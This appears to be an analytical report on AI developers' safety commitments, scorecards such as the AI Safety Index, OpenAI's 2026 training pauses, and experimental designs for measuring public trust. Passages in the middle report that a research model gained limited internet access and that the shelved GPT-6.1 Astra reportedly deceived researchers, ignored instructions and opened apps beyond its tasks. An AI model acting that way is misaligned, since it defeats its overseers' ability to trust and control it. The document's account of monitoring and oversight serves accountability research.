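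Bonta has also obtained safety promises by negotiation. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". An agreement with a regulator can be harder to abandon than a blog post, because the other party has to agree to any change. But it is hard to prove that a company has breached a promise that safety will be "prioritized".

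### Does the law reward thin promises?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write fewer rules. As Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." If Larch promises 200 hours of testing and completes 190, it risks a fine, but if it promises "appropriate testing", it can probably stop at 90 without risking one.

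OpenAI's two policies partly support this worry. The Frontier Governance Framework has no explicit equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development of a Critical model, but it covers more risks, including harmful manipulation. Gallagher's allegation that Anthropic designed its compliance document to be easy to pass also supports it, but neither example shows what the companies would have written without the law.

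Companies have also weakened policies for other reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. A company worried about falling behind competitors has far more at stake than a $1 million fine. The small penalty probably limits the incentive to write weak rules, but it also limits the incentive to obey demanding ones.

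Defenders of the law can reply that legislators don't yet know enough to write better rules. A test written into law in 2025 might be useless for a model released in 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, partly because it would have applied strict standards based on model size without adequately considering where people used the systems. SB 53 was deliberately less strict, and an analysis for the California Legislature called it "very light-touch". The law also requires a state agency to reconsider its main definitions every year from 2027, so its drafters expected them to become outdated.

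Uncertainty about the right capability thresholds is a good reason not to write them into law, but a much weaker reason not to require outside checks. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. Legislators could require such audits without knowing the right threshold for a dangerous model, but the law they passed does not include them.

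California has since partly reversed course. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws that Newsom signed in September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from certain compliance work after that. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations.

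OpenAI supported both audit laws. In August it had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Fortune (2026) reports that the company wanted the rules to go beyond reporting. OpenAI has an interest in stricter rules because they would also bind its competitors, but its request makes it harder to argue that developers and legislators can't yet identify any useful additions to the law.

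Legislators could add some requirements without settling any scientific question. They could let Larch choose between 90 and 200 hours of testing, but require it to state a number, date its tests and publish a line-by-line comparison whenever it changes the rule.

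## How often do developers keep their safety promises?

Nobody knows, and no published figure is close to a sound overall rate. Calculating one would require a list of every safety promise that has come due and a finding on whether each was kept. There is no agreed list. Developers make commitments in frameworks, blog posts, interviews and pledges to governments, and the count depends on how finely one divides them. The scoring of the White House commitments, for instance, split a single sentence into four questions.

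The disputed cases are also a poor sample of safety promises in general. The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, Grok Code Fast 1 and Claude Opus 4 became known because a journalist or campaigner thought something was wrong. When a company finishes a promised test on time, hardly anyone writes about it. Many other promises concern training, security or internal use, where outsiders can't see whether the company complied.

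### How the choice of cases changes the rate

Suppose that 100 of Larch's promises fell due last year, and that the company kept 90 and broke 10. An auditor who can see everything checks all 100 and reports a breach rate of 10%. A watchdog has to rely on tips and news stories. It hears about nine of the ten broken promises, but about only six of the 90 kept ones, which somebody had wrongly reported as broken. It investigates all 15, reaches the right answer every time, and reports this breach rate:

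9 ÷ (9 + 6) = 60%

Larch might describe 40 promises on its website, all of them kept, which would make the rate of broken promises zero. The watchdog could correct its figure if it knew that it was 13.5 times as likely to hear about a broken promise as a kept one, but to learn that, it would need to know about the cases it had missed.

Watchdogs' monitoring is also intermittent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Zach Stein-Perlman had last updated AI Lab Watch and a second site on companies' safety claims in September 2025. A count based on those sites would miss anything from the first half of 2026.

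Larch could lower its breach rate by promising less. If it had deleted the ten promises before breaking them, its breach rate would have been zero without any change in its conduct. Developers that have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause can no longer break the old versions, so their records may look better.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Index compares nine companies' safety practices using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of far more capable AI), governance, and information sharing. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

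| Company | Overall grade (score) | Grade for safety frameworks | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework published | Implementation, as the institute lists it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes | Yes | Substantial |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes | In progress |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes | Yes | In progress |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes | Yes | Substantial |
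| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes | No | |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No | No | |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes | Yes | In progress |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No | |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes | No | |

(The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but a C fits the way it converted the other companies' scores.)

The columns on Seoul are the closest measure of whether companies keep their promises. Like the other Seoul signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) had committed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen months after that summit, neither had done so. Z.ai confirmed this in its survey answer. Mistral did not return the survey, but it responded to the Index in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It argued that the grading penalises open models, because the businesses that use them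 can build in their own safety controls. This objection to the grading may be fair, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published a framework.

Two of the seven signatories in the Index, or 29%, broke their promise to publish a framework. The figure is reliable for this promise, which was clear and which anyone can check. But it covers only one promise, by companies that the institute chose mainly for their advanced models. It also doesn't show whether the other five published on time or followed their frameworks afterwards.

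The last column is much weaker evidence, since it relies largely on what companies say about themselves. Google told the institute that it had "fully implemented" everything its framework required for the risks it had detected, yet the institute's sheet lists Google's implementation as in progress. The institute also lists implementation as in progress for xAI, which did not answer the survey. OpenAI described its own implementation as in progress, which could mean it had done less than Google or was more candid.

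The survey did reveal some facts that outsiders could not otherwise have known. Google disclosed that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and had not mentioned them in the model card. The changes may have been harmless, but someone checking only the card would have assumed that Google released exactly what it had tested.

### Good practice and kept promises

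An overall grade in the Index mostly reflects how good a company's safety practices are. If reviewers gave equal weight to all ten indicators in the information-sharing area, the Seoul indicator would account for one-sixtieth of a company's overall score. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A concealed breach would therefore not lower a company's grade.

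A developer can get a high grade for its safety framework without keeping all its promises. Anthropic got the highest grade, although one reviewer wrote that its retreat from the pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Its framework could be weaker than it used to be and still be better than every other developer's.

At the other end of the table, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got the same grade for frameworks and nearly identical overall scores, although Z.ai had broken its promise to publish a framework and Alibaba had not signed the Seoul commitments. The institute reports that the four companies without frameworks gained some credit for signing general safety commitments, so a company could earn marks for a promise it later broke.

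One of the institute's main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". It concludes that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its evidence consists largely of speeches and lobbying:

- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said the world can't afford to delay on AI as it did on climate change. A trade association to which Google belongs opposed an AI safety bill in Illinois.
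- Sam Altman of OpenAI urged US senators to introduce licensing in 2023, then told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI did endorse the Illinois bill.
- Elon Musk told a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", while his company xAI took no public position on the Illinois bill.

These are good reasons not to judge a company's priorities by its leaders' speeches, but none of them is a broken safety commitment, because nobody had promised to support a particular law. Altman may have changed his mind, and Hassabis may disagree with his parent company. The institute's evidence on speeches and lobbying doesn't show that commitments are unreliable, because it doesn't compare specific promises with what the companies then did.

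Some of the institute's own policy positions also affect the grades. One indicator records whether companies endorse an October 2025 statement, backed by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another records whether they answered the institute's survey. Under the guidance for reviewers, a company should advocate stronger safety standards in public and in legislation to get an A for information sharing, so a developer that kept every promise but opposed a new safety law would fall short of an A in that category.

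As Axios points out, the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven reviewers, founded Encode, and Encode's Nathan Calvin sided with OpenAI's critics over GPT-5.3-Codex. A low grade can therefore partly reflect a disagreement about policy. That doesn't make the grades wrong, and the institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers.

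### What a different scorecard would reward

SaferAI, a non-profit research group, runs a scorecard that rates only companies' written safety frameworks. The scorecard and the Index are not independent, because the Index's section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading.

The grades for frameworks suggest how a ranking based on documents alone would differ. xAI comes fifth on frameworks but seventh overall, partly because it got an F for current harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. The frameworks ranking might be more useful to a reader who wants to know whether a company has thought about severe risks, but it shouldn't guide someone deciding whether to let a teenager use the product.

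Neither scorecard would reliably show whether Larch keeps its promises. If Larch wrote a demanding framework and ignored it, the document would still be rated highly. The Index score might reflect the problem, but only if it led to visible harm, poor test results or a public complaint. If Larch wrote two easy rules and followed both, it would score badly on either scorecard despite keeping every promise.

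The White House scores, which stay closer to specific pledges, put OpenAI narrowly ahead of Anthropic, whereas the Index ranks Anthropic higher. Both companies do well on all of these measures with published grades, but both have also faced some of the best-known accusations of broken promises. This can happen because publishing more detail earns a company higher marks from reviewers and also exposes it to critics.

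### Promises kept at a cost

A company that promises not to release an unsafe model keeps that promise by withholding the model. Anyone who starts from a list of releases will miss these cases, and if the company shelves the model quietly, there is no public record of the decision. OpenAI's steps in August and September 2026 therefore deserve as much attention as the alleged breaches.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | The reason it gave |
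|---|---|---|
| For two weeks, after the July break-in at Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To secure its research systems and extend its monitoring |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment first |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
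| Announced 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI described the first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and gave the restart date of the largest run in its September post on Astra. It reported the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

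### Did the framework require the August pause?

The Preparedness Framework might have required the August pause, because it calls for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The April 2025 version was probably still in force, since the Future of Life Institute listed it as current in June and on 18 August OpenAI still described revising it as future work.

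The pause appears to have been voluntary for most of the models involved. It followed the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, and covered OpenAI's latest models in general. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had rated Critical, so the rule on halting did not apply to the others. The framework does require "appropriate security controls" while OpenAI develops a model at the lower High level, and the break-in suggests that its controls were inadequate. OpenAI may therefore have had to fix them, but the framework doesn't require it to stop training in the meantime.

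Astra is harder to judge because the answer depends on when the duty to halt begins. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and on 1 September it confirmed them. If the duty begins when OpenAI assigns the rating, it began on 1 September, when the company already considered its safeguards sufficient. If it begins when the model reaches the threshold, it began earlier, and a partial pause may not have been enough, since OpenAI was still running some Astra training and evaluations on 18 August.

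OpenAI could have done so under the rule if it had already specified the necessary safeguards. In the August post it said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, but it did not say when it had defined them or whether they met the Critical standard. OpenAI may therefore have stopped more work on its other models than its framework required, and less work on Astra than the framework required.

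OpenAI's other policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, probably doesn't change this, because it mainly covers models that the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in cases where a model might get around oversight.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Other developers may have done the same without announcing it. Only days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Carrying on did not break Anthropic's general pledge to pause, because the company had dropped that pledge in February.

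### Did a new rule require the September pause?

By September, OpenAI also had to follow a monitoring procedure it had announced in August. The company's systems should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity during training or testing. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

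That procedure may have required staff to stop the run in which the research model got onto the internet. But it applies only to the activity that set off the alert, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, so most of that pause seems to have been voluntary. Confirming this would require details of the alert, when it went off and the decision that followed.

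OpenAI still launched two other new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the same period as the pause, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

### The model that OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest to a clear example of a developer keeping a safety promise when that meant withholding a model. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. Gangwar, drawing on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, says that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. During internal tests, the model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

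The Preparedness Framework very likely applied, because GPT-6 Astra had already reached the Critical threshold and OpenAI expected its successor to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI's safeguards must guard against severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Astra's hacking skills that deceives its testers could plausibly pose that risk. If OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards would not contain the risk, their own rule prohibited the release.

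But "the bar" might also have been an ordinary standard of reliability, which OpenAI could set as it liked. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company had "chosen" not to release the model, but a company also chooses whether to follow its rules. Shelving the model was consistent with the framework either way, though the framework may not have been the reason.

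It is also unclear how much the decision cost OpenAI. The company lost a planned launch, but it already had a new flagship to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released less than four weeks earlier. It may also have had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers might not have tolerated an assistant that opened apps without permission. The decision would be stronger evidence that OpenAI keeps its promises if the model had been safe enough to sell profitably but not safe enough to meet the framework.

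### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI announced each of these steps and did not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but they cannot tell how much of the shelved model's training it reused in later releases. They have little evidence of the training pauses beyond OpenAI's own statements, which vary slightly. In August it described a pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and in September it described pausing "certain frontier training".

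Some of OpenAI's disclosures were unflattering, which makes them more credible. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not previously covered every training run in which a model could use tools. It also reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running of models) it monitors. However, OpenAI had reasons to advertise its caution. It was facing questions about the Hugging Face break-in and, as Axios reported, preparing for an expected stock market listing.

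An auditor could check most of this quickly. The logs from OpenAI's computing clusters would show which training runs stopped and when, and what continued. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the most useful record would be the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's framework lets the company's leaders reject that advice, so an auditor would also need a dated record of their decision and reasons. California's law wouldn't make these records public, because it requires a release report only when a developer deploys a model.

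## How can one tell whether safety statements change what the public believes?

Suppose an auditor confirmed that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of OpenAI's safety rules. That would show that the company kept a promise, but not whether its announcement made anyone trust OpenAI more. Measuring the effect on trust would require knowing what the same people would have believed if OpenAI had said nothing.

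Nobody can directly observe whether a safety statement changed someone's beliefs, because each person either saw the statement or didn't. Comparing people who saw it with people who didn't is misleading, since people who already like a company are more likely to visit its website. If 60% of those who have read a developer's safety page trust the developer, compared with 35% of everyone else, the page may have persuaded its readers. But their existing views could also explain the whole gap.

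### The average treatment effect

Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the statement and Y(0) for the same person's outcome without it. If the outcome is trust, Y might be 1 for someone who trusts the developer and 0 for someone who doesn't. The average treatment effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E means the average over the whole population. In words, take what each person would believe with the statement, subtract what that person would believe without it, and average the differences. If 44% of people would trust the developer with the statement and 40% without it, the effect is 4 percentage points.

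One of the two outcomes is always missing, which is why *A Survey of Causal Inference Frameworks* (2022) treats causal inference as a missing data problem. Random assignment can't recover the missing outcome for any one person, but it can supply the missing average. In the standard version, which *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) describes, researchers fix the size of each group and make every possible way of dividing the participants equally likely. The groups then differ only by chance, even in traits that nobody measured, such as how much people liked the company beforehand. The group without the statement therefore shows roughly what the other group would have believed without it:

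average Y with the statement − average Y without it ≈ E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

An average effect can hide differences between people, though. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) includes an exercise on finding a treatment with a positive average effect that helps fewer than half of the people who get it. A safety statement could easily have this kind of effect. If it raised trust by 20 points on a 100-point scale for 30 people out of 100 and lowered it by 5 points for the other 70, the average effect would be +2.5 points, although most people would trust the company less.

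### Which belief or behaviour should researchers measure?

"Public trust in AI" covers several outcomes that can move in different directions.

| Outcome | A possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a statement | Ask which promises people have heard of, and include a fake one | Some people claim to have heard of the fake one |
| Understanding it | Ask what the developer must do if a model crosses its threshold | People can guess, or repeat a rule they don't believe |
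| Trusting the developer | Ask how likely the company is to keep a particular promise | The answer may reflect feelings about AI in general |
| Warranted trust | Compare people who learn that the company kept its promise with people who learn that it broke it | One person's level of trust can't show it |
| Support for regulation | Ask about a specific law, such as compulsory audits | A change in either direction is hard to interpret |
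| Use of the product | Record sign-ups and cancellations | Price, habit and employers also matter |

Researchers should first measure how many people have heard of a safety statement, even second-hand, because it can hardly persuade those who haven't. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei and 65% with Sam Altman in October 2026. These people might still have heard of Anthropic's or OpenAI's policies, but researchers shouldn't assume so.

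Survey questions about trust need to specify who is being trusted. In *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), YouGov asked about the leaders of major AI companies as a group, so the results can't show whether one company's promise improved that company's reputation. Questions can also be too technical. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included questions on how effective AI safety testing is, although the researchers expected people without a computing background to know little about it. People probably form some of their answers to such questions on the spot.

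Support for regulation is the hardest outcome to interpret. After reading a developer's safety framework, some people may come to trust the company and decide that a law is unnecessary, while others may conclude that the dangers are real and want a law more. If the two reactions cancel out, the average effect is zero, even though the statement changed many minds.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust in an AI model as warranted if changing the model's ability to do what people expect of it would change their trust. They give the example of a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. That user would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse, so the trust is unwarranted, even if the model is good.

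Their definition concerns models, but it also suits developers, because it treats trust as a belief that someone will keep a particular "contract", which must be named. A safety commitment is close to such a contract. If people trust Larch because its safety page is well written, their trust is unwarranted, even if Larch keeps its word.

### What texts and polls can't show

A close reading of companies' statements can show what they tell the public and what they leave out. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 safety-related documents collected by July 2025 from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", then coded the subjects the companies discussed and the language they used. Two of the researchers developed the codes together, and one applied them to all the documents.

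They found that the companies spread responsibility for safety across developers, users and governments, but rarely made clear who would be accountable for actual harm. The companies also presented themselves as the natural experts on safety and compared their work to established safety practices in other industries. Anthropic, for example, compared model evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and to test flights of new aircraft.

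These findings about the texts are useful, and the researchers published their documents and codes so that others can check them. But they sometimes go beyond the texts, as when they argue in their discussion that corporate communication works as a form of governance, "shaping public expectations while narrowing the space for accountability". The study included no readers, so it can't show whether public expectations changed. The researchers also couldn't be certain who the intended audiences were. A comparison with nuclear power might reassure one reader and alarm another, and most people may never see it.

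De and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call their method interpretive, say that their readings can't be generalised, and suggest that surveys or controlled experiments "could assess how audiences perceive and act on safety discourse". Their study would be a good starting point for such experiments because it identifies specific wording to test.

Polls measure public opinion directly, but a change in opinion after an announcement reflects everything that has happened since the previous poll. Navigator Research found that Americans' net view of AI (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share) rose from −9 points in September 2026 to +1 in early October. OpenAI's announcement on 28 September that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have contributed to the rise, but so may President Trump's summit with technology companies, calls for a slowdown from several AI leaders, and the mixture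 of good and bad news people were hearing about AI.

Shortly before, another poll had shown opinion moving the other way. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who saw AI's effect on society as negative had risen from 36% to 39% in a month. The two polls used different questions and dates, so they don't contradict each other, but neither can isolate the effect of one company's statement.

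### Five designs and how each can fail

The following designs all construct a comparison with people who didn't get the statement, or got a different one.

| Design | What it compares | What has to be true | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | Randomly chosen groups that read different texts | The groups differ only by chance, and people respond to the text as they would outside a survey | The survey makes people read something they would normally miss |
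| Vignettes with many varied features | Many versions of a description, assigned at random | The combinations are believable, and one version doesn't affect answers about the next | People weigh a neat list of features differently from a real company |
| Field experiment | People who randomly do or don't get a real message | The second group doesn't get the message some other way | Few people open the message, so the effect is hard to detect |
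| Before and after, with a control group | The change among exposed people and the change among others | Both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount | The groups were already moving apart |
| Survey interrupted by an unexpected event | People interviewed just before and just after | Nothing else changed, and the interview date is effectively random | Other news, or different kinds of people answering later |

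**Survey experiments** are the simplest to run. Researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a survey, so they can attribute differences in the answers to the versions, apart from random noise (EGAP, *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*). Bias from respondents guessing what the researcher wants and answering accordingly seems to be a fairly small problem, though it is a common worry. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for it by repeating five earlier designs with more than 12,000 participants, and argued that online survey experiments are robust to it. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concluded that the likely impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. A bigger problem is that the survey makes respondents read statements they might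 otherwise never see.

**Vignettes** suit questions about wording. Researchers could vary five features in a description of Larch: whether its promise contains a number, whether an outside auditor checks it, whether Larch has weakened it before, whether a law requires it, and whether Larch compares its tests to those of the nuclear industry. With two versions of each feature, there are 2⁵ = 32 descriptions. Each person reads a few at random, and the researchers estimate how much each feature changes trust, averaged over the other four. They might learn that an auditor affects trust far more than a number does. But people in the study would see the auditor's involvement in a short list, while a real customer might have to find it on page 40 of a system card.

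**Field experiments** come closest to ordinary life. Larch could email its safety statement to a random half of its customers and have a polling firm interview both halves a month later without mentioning the email. Customers who don't read the email would dilute the measured effect. If one in five reads it and it raises their trust by 4 points, the two halves would differ by only 0.8 points. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 59,000 completed interviews in each half.

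A large developer has enough customers for this and could also see whether they used its product more. Outsiders would need the developer's cooperation, and it might prefer not to publish an unflattering result. Researchers can also compare laboratory and field experiments directly. In *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) ran one of each at the same time and randomly assigned registered voters in one city between them, so that the two groups were similar.

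**Before-and-after comparisons** need a group that the news didn't reach. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, found such a group when the US government reported in April 2007 on the finances of Medicare, the health programme for older people. They asked the same people before and after the report whether Medicare or Social Security, the public pension scheme, would run short of money first. They then separated people whose main news source had carried the correct answer, Medicare, from everyone else.

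Among the exposed group, correct answers rose by about 8 points, from 42% to 49% (the researchers worked from unrounded figures). Among the others, they fell by 5, from 49% to 44%. The estimated effect is the difference between the changes:

8 − (−5) = 13 points

More than a third of this estimate comes from a 5-point fall in the less exposed group's scores, which news they hadn't seen could hardly have caused. The fall is included because the design rests on the assumption that the exposed group's scores would have fallen by the same amount without the news. With only 53 people in the exposed group and 110 in the other, chance could explain much of the result.

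**Interrupted surveys** rely on luck. Suppose a polling firm happened to be interviewing people about OpenAI in late September 2026, when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The firm could compare the answers from just before 28 September with those from just after. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, describe several ways in which such a comparison can go wrong, and this case has most of them:

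- OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna around then, and people may have been reacting to the new products.
- The announcement led to press reports that the shelved model had tried to deceive researchers, so the comparison would measure the effect of the announcement and the coverage together.
- Opinion of AI may already have been rising.
- OpenAI chose the date. A company can announce good safety news when it expects a friendly reception, or when it wants to distract people from something else.

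People who answer a survey late may also differ from those who answer early. They may be busier or live in areas that interviewers visit last. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* suggests that problems like these are common. It reports more than 45 million placebo tests, which look for an effect where there was no event to cause one, using survey data from 40 countries. Standard methods found a false effect in more than 10% of the tests, when the rate should have been 5%. A researcher who used this design to study OpenAI's announcement should therefore run the same analysis on several ordinary dates to see how often it finds a false effect.

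### A four-group test of warranted trust

For most questions about safety statements, a survey experiment is the sensible place to start, provided it does more than compare a statement with silence. Suppose researchers recruit 4,000 adults and assign 1,000 at random to each of four groups. Everyone reads a short profile of Larch, followed by a paragraph that depends on the group:

1. no safety statement, only some neutral facts about Larch's offices
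2. Larch's promise that outside testers will spend 200 hours attacking a model's safeguards before release
3. the same promise, with an independent auditor's finding that the testers spent 210 hours
4. the same promise, with the same auditor's finding that they spent 90 hours

The third and fourth paragraphs should match in length and tone, so that only the finding differs. Everyone then says whether they would trust Larch to keep a promise to test its next model before release. Because the question is about a future promise, the first group can answer it too, although it has read no promise.

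Here are two invented sets of results.

| Group | Trust Larch, first scenario | Trust Larch, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 40% | 40% |
| Statement | 44% | 44% |
| Statement, and Larch kept it | 45% | 52% |
| Statement, and Larch broke it | 43% | 24% |

A study with only the first two groups would find the same 4-point gain in both scenarios, so the last two groups are needed to tell the scenarios apart. In the first scenario, people hardly care whether Larch kept its promise, so most of the added trust comes from the promise itself. Even after Larch breaks its promise, 43% trust it, compared with 40% if it had promised nothing. In the second scenario, trust depends heavily on Larch's record, and breaking the promise reduces it by far more than making the promise raised it.

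This adapts a common test in research on automation, in which researchers vary how trustworthy a tool is and measure how much its users rely on it (*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, 2026). *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) proposes a similar test for the signs people use to judge a system, varying the quality a sign is meant to indicate and checking whether trust changes with it. It also warns about prominent signs that affect trust but are unrelated to quality.

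The second scenario would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the public's trust in AI companies is warranted. The experiment gives people an auditor's finding, which they often don't have outside it. The auditor would also have to be right, because if auditors tended to clear companies that had broken their promises, people who believed the auditors would trust the wrong developers.

Trust can also move in the right direction and still be too high. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) distinguishes trust that exceeds a system's trustworthiness, which leads to over-reliance, from trust that falls short of it. If 90% of people trusted Larch after a kept promise and 80% after a broken one, they would be responding to the evidence, but hardly enough. To judge whether either level of trust is right, researchers would need to know how often companies keep their next promise after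 keeping or breaking earlier ones, and nobody has that figure.

A second question, on whether Larch's model is safe, would be useful because a kept promise is only weak evidence of safety. If belief in the model's safety rose as much as trust in the promise, the finding would have improved people's judgement of the promise but distorted their judgement of the model's safety.

### How many people does the experiment need?

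With 1,000 people in each group, the 4-point difference between the first two groups is too small to be sure of. The 95% confidence interval is

0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 1,000 + 0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.04 ± 0.043

or from about −0.3 to 8.3 points. The results are compatible with no effect, or with one twice as large as the estimate. It would be wrong to report that the statement "had no effect", because most of the interval lies above zero.

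Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. For a true rise from 40% to 44%, the number of people needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.44 × 0.56) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 2,400

The 1.96 comes from the 95% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Four groups would need about 9,600 people in all. With only 1,000 people in each group, the power is about 44%, so the experiment would miss a real 4-point effect more than half the time.

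Many experiments are smaller. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes one that asked people to imagine working at a company whose AI model had subjective experience, and varied whether the scenario included safeguards. Each of its three groups had roughly 250 members of the public. That may have been enough for its own question, but if trust started at 40%, an experiment with groups of this size would reliably detect only changes of about 12 percentage points or more.

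The large difference between the last two groups in the second scenario would be easy to detect even in a small study. It is much harder to detect whether the statement affects some kinds of people more than others. To find out whether its effect was 4 points larger among one half of the public than among the other, researchers would need about 9,500 people in each group.

Researchers should also name their main comparison in advance. Six outcomes and three comparisons make 18 tests. If the tests were independent and the statement had no effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level would be about 60% (1 − 0.95¹⁸). The real figure would be lower because the outcomes are related, but still high enough for someone to find a publishable result by searching through the tests.

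### One forced reading and years of news

Even a large experiment only measures how people respond to a statement that a survey shows them, which can differ greatly from how the public responds to a real announcement. In March 2007, as part of the Medicare study, Barabas and Jerit gave some people a short paragraph with the facts they expected the government's upcoming report to announce. Of those who read it, 61% then answered the question about Medicare correctly, compared with 47% of those who didn't. After the real announcement, which produced 54 newspaper and television stories in five weeks, 45% of the people who hadn't read the paragraph answered correctly, no better than before.

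The paragraph in the survey experiment also raised the share of people who thought Medicare was in crisis from 29% to 40%, while the real announcement left it at 29%. The researchers found that people whose news source had covered the facts learned something, but found no clear change in their beliefs. They had only about a 54% chance of detecting a change as large as the one in the survey, so they couldn't rule out a change that large. Still, a national forecast based on the survey experiment would have been badly wrong. A new version of a safety framework probably gets less news coverage than the Medicare report did.

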